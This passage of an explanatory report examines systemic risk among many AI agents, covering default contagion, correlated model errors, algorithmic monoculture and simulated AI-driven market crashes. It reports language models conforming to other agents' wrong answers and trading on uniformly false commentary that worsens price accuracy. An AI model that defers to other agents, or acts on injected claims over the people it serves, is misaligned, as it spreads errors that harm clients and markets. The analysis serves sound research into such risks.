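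Payments in a larger network can be calculated by first assuming that everyone pays in full. Under that assumption, only A falls short. Reducing A's payment to 4 leaves B short as well, and reducing B's payment to 7 causes no further defaults. This order shows that B defaults only because A does.

Debts that run in a circle need the same treatment. If C also owes A 5 and can pay it out of what B sends, A has 9 to pay B. B then has 12 and pays C in full. Only A defaults, although its own cash has not changed. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one.

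In this calculation, a default destroys no money. If A's failure instead freezes its account, B receives nothing from A and has only 3 to pay a debt of 10. If B's account is then frozen too, C receives nothing. With the same debts, C ends up with 7 if defaulters' remaining money is paid out and 0 if it is frozen.

### Dense links absorb small losses and spread large ones

*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) makes the harsher assumption that a lender recovers nothing when a borrower defaults. It simulates 1,000 banks. For every 100 units of assets, each bank has lent 20 to other banks in equal parts, and it fails if it loses more than 4. A bank with four borrowers loses 5 when one of them defaults, so it fails. A bank with eight borrowers loses 2.5 per default, so it survives one default but not two.

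Links therefore protect a bank against a single default while exposing it to several, much as in Watts's threshold model. For each average number of links per bank, Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 networks, removed one random bank from each, and counted contagion when more than 5% of banks failed. With an average of three or four links, contagion occurred in about 80% of runs. With an average above eight, it occurred in at most five of the 1,000 runs, but every bank failed each time.

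When Gai and Kapadia replaced the total loss with a partial one, contagion became less likely but the overall pattern remained. Falling asset prices made outbreaks larger. Smaller buffers made contagion more likely, so a general downturn can make a system fragile even if it has withstood many individual failures. In a later version (2010), they applied this to the banking crisis, arguing that the system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future resilience.

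Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found the size of loss at which dense links turn from a protection into a danger. In their model, n banks have equal total debts to one another. Each earns a and must first pay v to outside creditors, such as depositors, which leaves a − v to spare. If one bank suffers a loss, the critical size is

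n × (a − v),

the spare cash of the whole system.

The table gives the number of defaults among 20 agents, including the agent that suffers the initial loss. Each agent has 1 unit to spare, and the agents' debts are large enough to pass losses on.

| Loss at one agent | Each agent owes all 19 others | Each agent owes only the next one in a ring | Two separate groups of ten, fully linked inside |
|---|---|---|---|
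| 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 14 | 10 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Each of the 20 agents has 1 unit to absorb losses. If one agent loses 15, it absorbs 1 and passes on 14. In the dense network, 19 creditors share the 14, and each can afford its 0.74. In the ring, one creditor takes the full 14, absorbs 1 and passes on 13. If the loss is 30, the 20 agents don't have enough between them to cover it, so the whole dense network fails. Splitting the agents into two separate groups of ten then saves half of them, because the failed group's outside creditors bear the rest of the loss. But if the loss is 15, the same split causes ten defaults, compared with one in the dense network.

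The best design therefore depends on the size of the loss to guard against. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the sharp reversal for equal banks, a single loss and assets that fetch nothing in a forced sale. They also show that scaling up every debt by the same factor increases fragility. Measures based on eigenvectors, which are used to judge how errors circulate, may not identify the bank whose failure would do the most damage, they find.

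### Agents that must agree despite delays

Agents that have to agree on a number can push one another away from agreement even when none of them stops working. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that negotiate a meeting time. Each agent continually moves its proposed time towards its neighbours' proposals, but it reacts to information that is a fixed delay τ old, and random disturbances also shift its proposal. An agent fails if its proposal ends up too far from the group's average.

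In the long run, the agents' deviations from the average follow a joint normal distribution, which Liu and colleagues calculate from the links, the delay and the noise. Seeing one agent's deviation then changes the forecast for another. If agent i is y away from the average, the forecast for agent j has

mean = ρ × (σⱼ/σᵢ) × y and standard deviation = σⱼ × √(1 − ρ²),

where σᵢ and σⱼ are the agents' usual standard deviations and ρ is their correlation.

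Suppose both standard deviations are one minute, the correlation is 0.6, and agent i is three minutes late. Agent j is then expected to be about 1.8 minutes late, with a standard deviation of 0.8 minutes. Its chance of being more than two minutes off schedule rises from 5% to 40%. Liu and colleagues measure risk by the average size of the worst deviations, and for the worst 10% this average rises from 2.1 to 3.2 minutes. When another agent deviates, a short formula updates the forecast without repeating the full calculation.

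Delay makes agents overcorrect, because they respond to where their neighbours used to be. For 20 agents all linked to one another with a delay of 0.05, Liu and colleagues' formula gives the least disagreement, measured as variance, at a link strength of about 0.74. The variance is six times as large at a strength of 1.5, and the corrections grow without limit above 1.57. In their examples with 20 agents, adding neighbours sometimes raised the risk for agents close to those that had already failed. In a star network, the central agent faced the highest risk.

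These forecasts use one agent's deviation to predict another's, but they don't establish that the first caused the second. Agent j may have caused agent i to deviate, and then stopping i would not help j. The forecasts also assume that opinions are numbers that change smoothly. Language-model agents negotiating a delivery date might jump from one date to another, or refuse to move at all. Liu and colleagues checked their lower limit on the risk on 10,000 random networks, but all their tests are simulations of the equations.

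### What a real application would need

Most of this theory applies to AI agents only by analogy. Darius and colleagues used scenarios to analyse a power grid run by interacting agents, and they describe research on such systemic risks as just beginning.

| Model | Evidence from AI agents or their services | Data a real application would need |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | A retry storm in one benchmark's tests; apparently no test of a cascade across several substitutes | Normal and peak loads, capacities, order of substitutes, rules for retries |
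| Interdependent networks | Apparently none | Which agents and services need each other, and which have backups |
| Default | Apparently none | Who owes whom, how much and by when; cash; order of repayment |
| Delayed agreement | Apparently none | Delays, size of disturbances, how strongly agents respond to one another |

The overload model is the easiest to apply, because a company can log its own agents' requests and switch off a service to see where the requests go instead. It would also need to know whether rejected requests count towards a provider's limit, and whether two apparently separate services run on the same computers.

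Data on debts may be harder to obtain, since the debts are recorded in many owners' accounts. The debts may also be small. An agent that pays in advance from a prepaid balance owes nothing, so it cannot pass on a default, although it can still leave a seller without expected orders. An agent with a credit line can pass on a default, and the relevant cash is then whatever its owner is willing to pay, not the balance the agent controls.

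Capacity is the larger gap, because a company cannot learn from its own tests how much of a substitute's spare capacity other customers would use in a real outage, when their agents would switch at the same time.

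## What happens when many agents run on the same model?

Agents that run on the same model can fail together without any contact, as the fifty purchasing agents did when they misread the same price list. Suppose each of the fifty misreads 2% of price lists. On average, one agent misreads each list, whether or not the agents share a model. If their mistakes are independent, more than five agents misread the same list only about once in 2,000 lists, but if they always err together, all fifty misread one list in fifty. Testing a single agent can't distinguish these cases, because its error rate is 2% in both.

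### A better algorithm that leaves both users worse off

Sharing a model can do harm even without such a blunder. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own private ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

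Take three candidates worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the standard models of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for the private rankings and 2.17 for the algorithm, a private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm then hires, on average, a candidate of this value:

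| | Other firm uses a private ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Private ranking | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it and get 123.6 each, less than the 124.1 they would each have got if both had kept their private rankings. When the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, which happens 12.7% of the time, both firms miss that person. With private rankings, the second firm has an independent chance to hire the best candidate if the first one doesn't, and both miss that person only 11.6% of the time.

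Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for private rankings of any accuracy, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that creates this trap, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions. Under Plackett–Luce, another common model, a firm does equally well whether it shares its rival's ranking or uses an equally accurate one of its own. With some kinds of noise and 15 candidates, sharing is better for the firm.

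The losses in their examples are small. In one with two firms the loss is about 4%, and in one with three the firms get a value of 0.551 each instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, for any number of firms and rankings, selfish choices achieve at least half of the best possible total. This requires that no candidate has a negative value and, roughly, that every ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. If rankings can violate the second condition without restriction, the loss has no limit. A language model that reliably ranks the worse of two suppliers higher violates this condition, so the bound doesn't cover a shared misconception.

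Totals also don't show who bears the errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate real résumés, then simulated firms that each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the difference isn't all error.

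### Why adding agents stops helping

Many outcomes depend on the average of what agents do. A market price, for example, responds to the balance of all orders. Suppose each of N agents makes an error with mean zero and variance s, and let r be the average correlation between two agents' errors. The variance of the sum consists of N variances of s and N(N − 1) covariances that average rs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

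[Ns + N(N − 1)rs] / N² = (1 − r)s/N + rs.

The first term shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows, but the second does not depend on N, so adding agents cannot bring the total below it.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated s at 0.021 and the floor rs at about 0.010 for language models making trading decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

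| Agents | Variance of the average error | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

Averaging ten agents nearly halves the variance, but going from ten to 1,000 reduces it by only another tenth. A thousand of these agents are about as reliable as two independent ones. Ross and colleagues checked the formula on groups of two to eight drawn from their models, so the figure for 1,000 is an extrapolation. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every agent always orders 5% too much, the average is 5% too high at any population size.

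### How similar are the errors of real models?

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found an even higher floor among copies of one model. Their agents, all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone, and markets of 5 to 40 agents were about equally accurate. The agents could have influenced one another through the market price, which they could all see. But when Llama agents answered separately, the correlation was still 0.59, so most of it did not depend on contact.

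Across four small models from different developers, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that using questions about common misconceptions may have raised both figures.

Larger commercial models are not necessarily more varied. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model to forecast 568 events with known outcomes, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates how much the models share mistaken beliefs, because some of the correlation is unavoidable. If three forecasters all correctly give an event a 60% chance and it does not happen, all three have the same error without having misjudged anything.

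Kim and colleagues' main comparison avoids this problem because it uses questions with fixed answers and counts only those that both models got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two wrong models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. When both were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

### Better models in a simulated market

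Ross and colleagues test whether such similarity grows with ability and how it affects a market. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its orders. They subtracted from each order the part explained by the gap between price and value, and compared the remainders across all 21 pairs of models.

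The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests. A pair's average score, together with whether its two models shared a provider, explained 48% or 58% of the variation, depending on the test. Sharing a provider made no significant difference on its own. Kim and colleagues found that it did matter, but on the 71-model leaderboard it raised agreement by only about two percentage points. Ross and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, since at most four of their 21 pairs shared a provider. The result for ability is also less certain than its p-value of about 0.001 suggests, because each model appears in six pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent.

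The "non-corrective" part of an order includes any response to price movements or analysts' views. Good traders might reasonably share these responses, so this part need not be a mistake. More capable models could agree more with each other simply because they interpret the same information correctly.

A higher correlation also doesn't guarantee a higher floor. If r doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while s halves from 0.04 to 0.02, the floor, rs, stays at 0.012. Ross and colleagues recognise that either change could outweigh the other, but they report only that correlation rises with ability. The floor did rise in one case tested by Begin and colleagues. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on preferred answers increased its accuracy from 68% to 78% and its error correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. For right-or-wrong answers, s is the share right times the share wrong, so s fell from 0.218 to 0.171, but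 rs rose from 0.101 to 0.128.

Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each run, some traders placed random orders and the others all used the same language model. The model traders received the price, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as model traders replaced random ones.

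With no random traders left, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was larger for models with greater general ability, though three models are too few to establish a rule. The ranking is probably explained by how the models traded on a gap of a given size, with Gemini the most aggressive and Sonnet the most cautious. Similar behaviour was useful here because the agents were all responding to a roughly correct estimate.

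In a further experiment, every agent received eight pieces of commentary in every round. When the commentary was neutral and mixed, the models still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. But when all eight pieces claimed that the value estimate was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower one, adding more model traders made the price less accurate. With only model traders, the average error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for the Gemini model.

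These results come from five runs per condition in the first market experiment and three in the second. By design, every agent received the same false commentary with an instruction to act on it, and none had a dissenting source. The experiment therefore measures the damage a shared falsehood does under these conditions, but not how often they would occur or how many dissenting reports would prevent the damage.

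It also concerns shared information more than a shared model. Ross and colleagues separate the two by dividing an agent's error into a part common to its model family, a part common to every agent in the same environment, and an individual part. Suppose their variances are 4, 3 and 3. In a large population from one family, the variance of the average error cannot fall below 4 + 3 = 7. Splitting the population equally among four families lowers this limit to 4/4 + 3 = 4, and adding more families cannot lower it below 3. The false commentary increases the environmental part, which mixing models does not reduce.

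### Rare shocks and agents that follow one another

Variance is a poor guide when the danger is a rare event that hits everyone. Nagaraj and Lee instead measure the average harm in the worst few percent of periods. In their common-shock model, the harm from agent i is

Lᵢ = aᵢMB + xᵢ,

where B is 1 if the shock occurs and 0 otherwise, M is the size of the shock, aᵢ is the agent's exposure to it, and xᵢ is the agent's own independent harm, with mean m. In a large population with an average exposure of 1, the independent parts average out and the harm per agent approaches MB + m. If the shock has probability c, and the worst periods make up a share w that is at least as large as c, the average harm in those periods is

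Mc/w + m.

When M = 1, c = 3%, w = 5% and m = 0.15, the worst five of every 100 periods are three with the shock, when harm is 1.15, and two without it, when harm is 0.15. Average harm is 0.75 in those five periods and 0.18 over all 100. Adding agents changes neither average. If the shock never occurred, a large population would have a harm of 0.15 in every period.

Agents may also respond to one another. Nagaraj and Lee add k times the average harm of the other agents to each agent's own harm, so k measures how strongly agents follow the group. The population's average then has to equal MB + m plus k times itself, which gives

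average harm = (MB + m) / (1 − k).

Following the group therefore multiplies all harm by 1/(1 − k), the same factor as when failures trigger further failures. At k = 0.6, harm in the worst periods rises from 0.75 to 1.875. Without a shock, harm is higher in every period, but no period is especially bad.

This changes if agents follow the group more closely under stress. Suppose the agents share no model and there is no shock to any agent's own harm, but k rises from 0.1 in calm periods to 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful. Average harm then rises from 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 in calm periods to 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 in stressful ones.

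| Case | Average harm | Average in the worst 5% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| No shock, k = 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Shock, k = 0 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Shock, k = 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.875 |
| No shock, k = 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| No shock, k = 0.1 when calm and 0.6 under stress | 0.173 | 0.292 |

In the last case, running every agent on a different model would not help, because the same stress reaches all of them at once. If separate groups of agents come under stress at different times, the excess over average harm shrinks slowly as the number of groups grows, from 0.119 with one group to 0.023 with 16. But a market-wide panic would reach all the groups together.

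These numbers are again illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call rising deference a conjecture that no experiment has tested directly. The indirect evidence is mixed. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer endorsed by seven other participants. The models switched to it in 13.3% of trials on average, and in 6.7% when asked to reason first. As a rough estimate of k, 13.3% would mean a multiplier of only 1.15. But the models conformed more on tasks they found harder, which fits the conjecture. The rate fell to 6.9% when the prompt attributed the wrong answers to a different model family. Mixing models could therefore make agents less likely to follow the group, if they know which models the others run on.

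Nine larger models in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave other people's or agents' decisions too much weight when every source was only 55% reliable, and too little when sources were 67% or 70% reliable. This also fits the conjecture, but each reliability level used a different scenario (legal, medical or investment), so the scenario may have caused the difference. Unreliable evidence is also only one kind of stress, and nobody seems to have varied either time pressure or the consequences of being wrong on its own.

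### Do only prevention and less sharing help?

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that, for irreversible harm, only two measures lower the floor: preventing agents from taking the dangerous action, and reducing the share of agents exposed to the common shock. In their example, the harm has size 1. An exposed agent causes it with probability 0.5 during the shock and 0.01 otherwise. If g is the exposed share and v the strength of prevention, from 0 to 1, the average harm in the worst 5% of periods is

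0.01 + g × (0.5 − 0.01) × (1 − v) × 0.03/0.05.

With everyone exposed and no prevention, this is 0.304. Either halving the exposed share or applying prevention at half strength reduces it to 0.157. Detection has no effect because, by assumption, it always comes after the irreversible action.

The conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. If a bank holds large payments for an hour, its staff can detect a mistake before the money leaves. The model counts this hold as prevention, so part of the conclusion follows from how prevention is defined. The model also assumes that the shock hits all exposed agents at once, but a company can release a new AI model to 1% of its agents first. Nagaraj and Lee treat this staged release as a reduction in exposure, but it protects the other 99% only if someone detects the fault in the first group.

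The theorem holds the other quantities in the formula fixed, but changing them can help too. Halving the 3% probability of the shock, perhaps by testing updates more thoroughly, also gives 0.157. Limiting the size of each transaction reduces the harm itself. When agents can persuade one another to take the dangerous action, Nagaraj and Lee also suggest restricting which other agents each one may contact, to keep the branching ratio down. Lower deference would also help by reducing the multiplier. In their framework, review and rollback are effective for harm that can be undone.

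The conclusion therefore holds when many agents take an irreversible action at once, before anyone can react, and the probability and size of the shock are taken as given. It doesn't justify the broader claim in the paper's abstract that the system-wide part of the risk "cannot be diversified, detected away, or reversed".

How much it would help for agents to share less depends on what they share. With the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, the variance of the average error in a large population running on one model cannot fall below 0.68 times the error variance of a single agent. Moving half the population to a second, equally accurate model lowers this floor to 0.54. If the second model's error variance is 50% higher, the floor is 0.67, so mixing the models gains almost nothing. As in the hiring example, greater independence helps only if the loss of accuracy is small enough.

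Agents on different models may also read the same news or depend on the same computers. In the next section's simulations, diversifying providers does not reduce market-wide selling. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists similar behaviour by agents and dependence on a few cloud and model providers as separate systemic risks. Two purchasing agents on different models may misread different price lists, but if the same cloud company hosts them, both stop working when it fails.

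## How can automated selling turn a price fall into a crash?

A price fall can become a crash when it triggers automatic selling that lowers the price enough to trigger more. This can start without any false message or unpaid debt, even when every selling rule works as its owner intended. Whether the selling dies out depends on how much money is traded under such rules, how strongly the rules react to a fall, and how far their sales move the price.

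### The loop and its critical share

One common kind of selling rule protects a minimum level of wealth. Suppose a client has €100 and never wants to have less than €80. The agent keeps three times the gap between the client's wealth and that minimum, or €60, in stocks and the rest in cash. If stocks fall by 10%, the stock holding drops to €54 and the client's wealth to €94. The rule now allows only 3 × €14 = €42 in stocks, so the agent sells €12 worth. In this example, the agent sells about 1.2% of the client's initial wealth for every 1% that stocks fall.

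Some automatic rules buy when prices fall. A rule that always keeps 60% of the client's wealth in stocks would buy €2.40 worth after the same drop, which would support the price.

Price impact is how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives the critical share for the simplest case, in which impact is linear and twice as much selling lowers the price twice as far. Suppose agents manage a share a of the whole market, and a fraction f of that money follows a rule that sells s for each unit of price fall. Let D be a normal day's trading as a share of the market's value, and λ the price fall caused by net selling equal to a full day's trading. A fall of x triggers sales of afsx, which lower the price by a further gx, where

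g = a × f × s × λ / D.

That second fall triggers a third of g²x, and so on. As with failures that trigger further failures, the total is x / (1 − g) if g is below 1. Setting g to 1 gives the critical share,

a* = D / (f × s × λ).

Suppose half of the agents' money follows the rule above, so f = 0.5 and s = 1.2. A normal day's trading is 0.4% of the market's value, and net selling of that amount lowers the price by 2%. The critical share is then one third. If agents manage 20% of the market, a 2% fall makes them sell 0.24% of it, or 60% of a normal day's trading, which lowers the price by another 1.2%. The next round of selling lowers it by 0.72%, and later rounds bring the total fall to 5%.

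For large orders, market researchers often use a square-root law instead, where four times as much selling moves the price only twice as far. The table compares the two laws for an initial fall of 2%. A full day's net selling lowers the price by 2% under both.

| Share of market managed by agents | Total fall, linear impact | Total fall, square-root impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
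| 30% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 40% | no limit | 5.7% |

Under the square-root law, the loop does more damage when agents manage little of the market and less when they manage a lot, and there is no critical share. But the table assumes that volatility stays constant. In the usual form of the law, impact is proportional to volatility. Volatility rises in a crash, so each sale then moves the price further.

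### Crashes before AI agents

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American stocks fell by 22.6%, the largest one-day fall in history according to Bernhardt and Eckblad's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of using computer models to reduce their stock holdings as prices fell. They usually did this by selling futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index. Portfolio insurers made about 40% of that day's futures sales, not counting sales by market makers, according to *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007). The insurers still had sales to make because of the previous week's fall, and some other institutions guessed this and sold before them.

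The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes this "Cascade Theory" as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. Regulators and exchanges disagreed about it at the time. According to Carlson, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's inquiry found that portfolio insurance contributed to the crash but could not by itself explain its size. The acting head of the futures regulator argued that trading records did not fit a cascade at all. The 40% figure can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't show how much others would have sold anyway.

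In August 2007, quantitative funds that held similar stocks cut their positions at the same time. Kohli treats this as a precedent for agents with overlapping portfolios.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the feedback loop involved trading volume as well as price. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by two American regulators, the CFTC and SEC. An institution had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts. Chilton (2010), a member of one of the regulators, valued them at over $4 billion in the statement *Crash Cart*. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to passages of the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), high-speed traders rapidly bought and resold the contracts among themselves, and the price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The program sold more as volume rose,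 as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains.

At a rate of 9%, such a program sells faster and faster by itself if each contract it sells leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute. The institution had made a sale of similar size before, with a program that also took price and time into account. That sale took five hours, according to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, but this time the program sold about 35,000 contracts in under 14 minutes.

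### A simulated market of AI-advised investors

Kohli simulates what might happen if AI agents managed many private investors' savings. The market has 20 American stocks and a few thousand clients, whose agents follow written rules instead of calling a language model. Each client has one model provider. An agent's view of each stock combines a part shared across all providers, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to its client. Agents also expect recent returns to continue.

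An agent updates its preferred portfolio only when it talks with its client, which has a 10% chance of happening on a quiet day and a 40% chance after a market move of two standard deviations. The risk rules run every day, and agents make all trades immediately. Half of the agents have a volatility target. For example, a client who normally keeps 60% in stocks has a target of 12% a year, and if the portfolio's estimated volatility doubles to 24%, the agent halves the stock holding. Separately, 30% of agents halve their holdings once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak, and buy back after a partial recovery.

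The agents' trades move prices according to the square-root law, applied to their combined recent net buying or selling that the market hasn't yet absorbed. This backlog shrinks by 5% a day. The rest of each day's price change comes from actual returns between 1990 and 2022, which Kohli cuts into blocks of about 20 days and reshuffles, so that calm and volatile periods stay intact. Kohli gives the largest provider 80.5% of clients, matching its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and assumes in the main case that agents manage 5% of the market.

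Kohli calculates how many independent investors would produce views as varied as those of the whole population. Let h be the part of the variation in views that is specific to each client, c the correlation between different providers' views, and H the chance that two random clients share a provider, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Two clients' views then have a correlation of 1 − h if they share a provider and (1 − h)c if they don't. The average correlation is

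r = (1 − h) × [H + (1 − H)c],

and N clients are worth N / [1 + (N − 1)r] independent ones, which approaches 1/r as N grows. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, r is 0.49 and the result is about 2.0, however many clients there are. Even a very large number of equally popular providers would raise it only to 3.5.

The value of c comes from Ross and colleagues' work on correlated errors, but h is an assumption. If 80% of the variation were specific to each client, the same formula would give about 6 independent investors.

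Kohli measures danger by the five-day price fall, caused by the agents' own trading, that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. This tail loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Quadrupling the agents' share roughly doubled the loss, as expected from the square-root law. Volatility rose only from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the growing risk of large falls.

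For comparison, Kohli simulated an older kind of automatic adviser that had the same views as the AI agents but checked each client's portfolio only every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with AI agents as with the older advisers, depending on the agents' share of the market. These ratios are imprecise. At a 5% share, the estimate was 1.82 ± 0.79, so the true ratio could be close to 1.

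Kohli also replayed seven real periods of market stress with agents added. In this model, the danger comes mainly from fast crashes. With agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 crash deepened by 858 basis points, from a fall of 39.7% to one of about 48%, and the 1998 crisis deepened by 253 basis points. In 2008, however, the lowest point was 148 basis points higher than without agents, because the agents sold early in the long decline and bought back before the bottom.

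### Shared views and shared selling rules

In Kohli's simulation, tail losses did not rise as clients became concentrated on fewer providers, and may even have fallen slightly. An agent that prefers one stock usually sells another to buy it. Clients with similar views therefore buy many of the same stocks and sell many of the same others, which causes little net selling of the market as a whole, even if all the clients are equivalent to only two independent investors. By contrast, a volatility target or loss limit makes agents sell across all their stocks at once.

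In runs with stronger views, price distortions between stocks rose from 3.27% to 4.45%, while market-wide tail losses stayed about the same (1.95% and 1.86%).

Under the square-root law, crowding can even soften a general sell-off. Suppose a full day's net trading moves a price by 1%, and agents have sold one day's trading of stock A and bought the same amount of stock B, so A is down 1% and B is up 1%. A risk rule then makes them sell half a day's trading of each. Net sales of A now total 1.5 days' trading, so A is down √1.5 = 1.22%. Net purchases of B drop to half a day's trading, so B is still up √0.5 = 0.71%. The two stocks are down 0.26% on average. Without the earlier trades, both would have fallen 0.71%. Under linear impact, the average fall would be 0.5% in either case.

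Kohli tested this explanation by repeating the runs with linear impact. The link between concentration and smaller tail losses weakened, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show a clear difference.

Shared views move the whole market when they concern all stocks. Kohli made agents too pessimistic about all stocks for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when the error affected only a dominant provider with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it affected only one of ten equally sized providers. When the error affected every provider, the market fell by 1.2 to 1.3%, whatever their market shares.

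### Which safeguards worked?

Kohli compared several safeguards using the same clients, views and underlying returns.

| Change | Effect on tail losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | +0.2% |
| Client-specific part of views raised from 40% to 80% | +6% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Risk rules with varied settings | −52% |
| Cap on agents' total trading in stress | −35% |
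| Last three combined | −63% |

When agents' net trading exceeds 20% of a normal day's volume, the cap limits it to 10%. Used alone, the cap was active on almost 15% of days, which would be a considerable intrusion. Combined with the other two measures, it was needed on only 0.7% of days.

The measures did not clearly harm clients, although the estimates of client welfare are very uncertain. Under 14 alternative assumptions, the combined measures reduced tail losses by 59 to 70%. In the replay of 2020, they cut the extra fall from 858 to 252 basis points, with a margin of error of 263.

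The best way to limit losses depends on which selling rule the agents follow. Varying the agents' settings cut tail losses by 65% when they all had volatility targets, but by only 8% when they all had loss limits, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Spreading trades over five days worked better for loss limits (34%) than for volatility targets (19%). Kohli's linear theory had suggested the opposite, with varied settings for loss limits and spread-out trades for volatility targets. The theory included only agents' reactions to price moves they had caused, but most volatility in the simulation came from outside, and slower trading can't reduce that.

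All these results come from simulations by one author, and no data yet exist on how such agents trade at scale. The numbers also vary considerably between sets of runs. The main case gave a tail loss of 1.41% in one set and 1.95% in another. The model represents the rest of the market only through the price-impact law, so professional traders can neither step in to buy nor sell ahead of the agents. When Kohli let impact rise more steeply in stressed markets, one of three simulated markets collapsed without the safeguards, though all three survived with them. This case shows that the square-root law doesn't guarantee stability.

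### Is a shared model the main danger?

Nagaraj and Lee conclude from their common-shock model that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. Kohli argues that the rules matter more than the model for market-wide selling. In a forecasting test on 240 simulated economies, the concentration of providers did not predict later tail losses, but an index combining the agents' total trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in them.

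The models disagree largely because they assume agents share different things. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents share a harmful action. In Kohli's, they usually share opinions about which stocks are better, and the effects of these opinions mostly cancel out across the market. When Kohli instead gives agents a shared error about all stocks, a dominant provider becomes dangerous in this model too. Ross and colleagues' market has only one asset, so a shared view leads directly to net buying or selling.

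The more important assumption in Kohli's simulation is that the selling rules do not depend on the provider. Moving clients to ten different models leaves every volatility target and loss limit unchanged, so it is not surprising that the selling they cause doesn't fall. If language models chose the rules themselves, agents on the same model might choose the same loss limit, and using more providers could then help. An experiment could test this by asking several models to set loss limits for the same clients and measuring how much the answers differ. Until then, Kohli's result supports varying the rules directly, but it is weak evidence that regulators can ignore which models the agents use.

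### Faster crises

In the linear formula, the speed of selling doesn't change the total fall, but in practice slower selling can give new buyers time to arrive between rounds. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), whose game-theoretic model Kohli cites, argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe because the systems use common data, decide quickly and respond to what they expect others to do.

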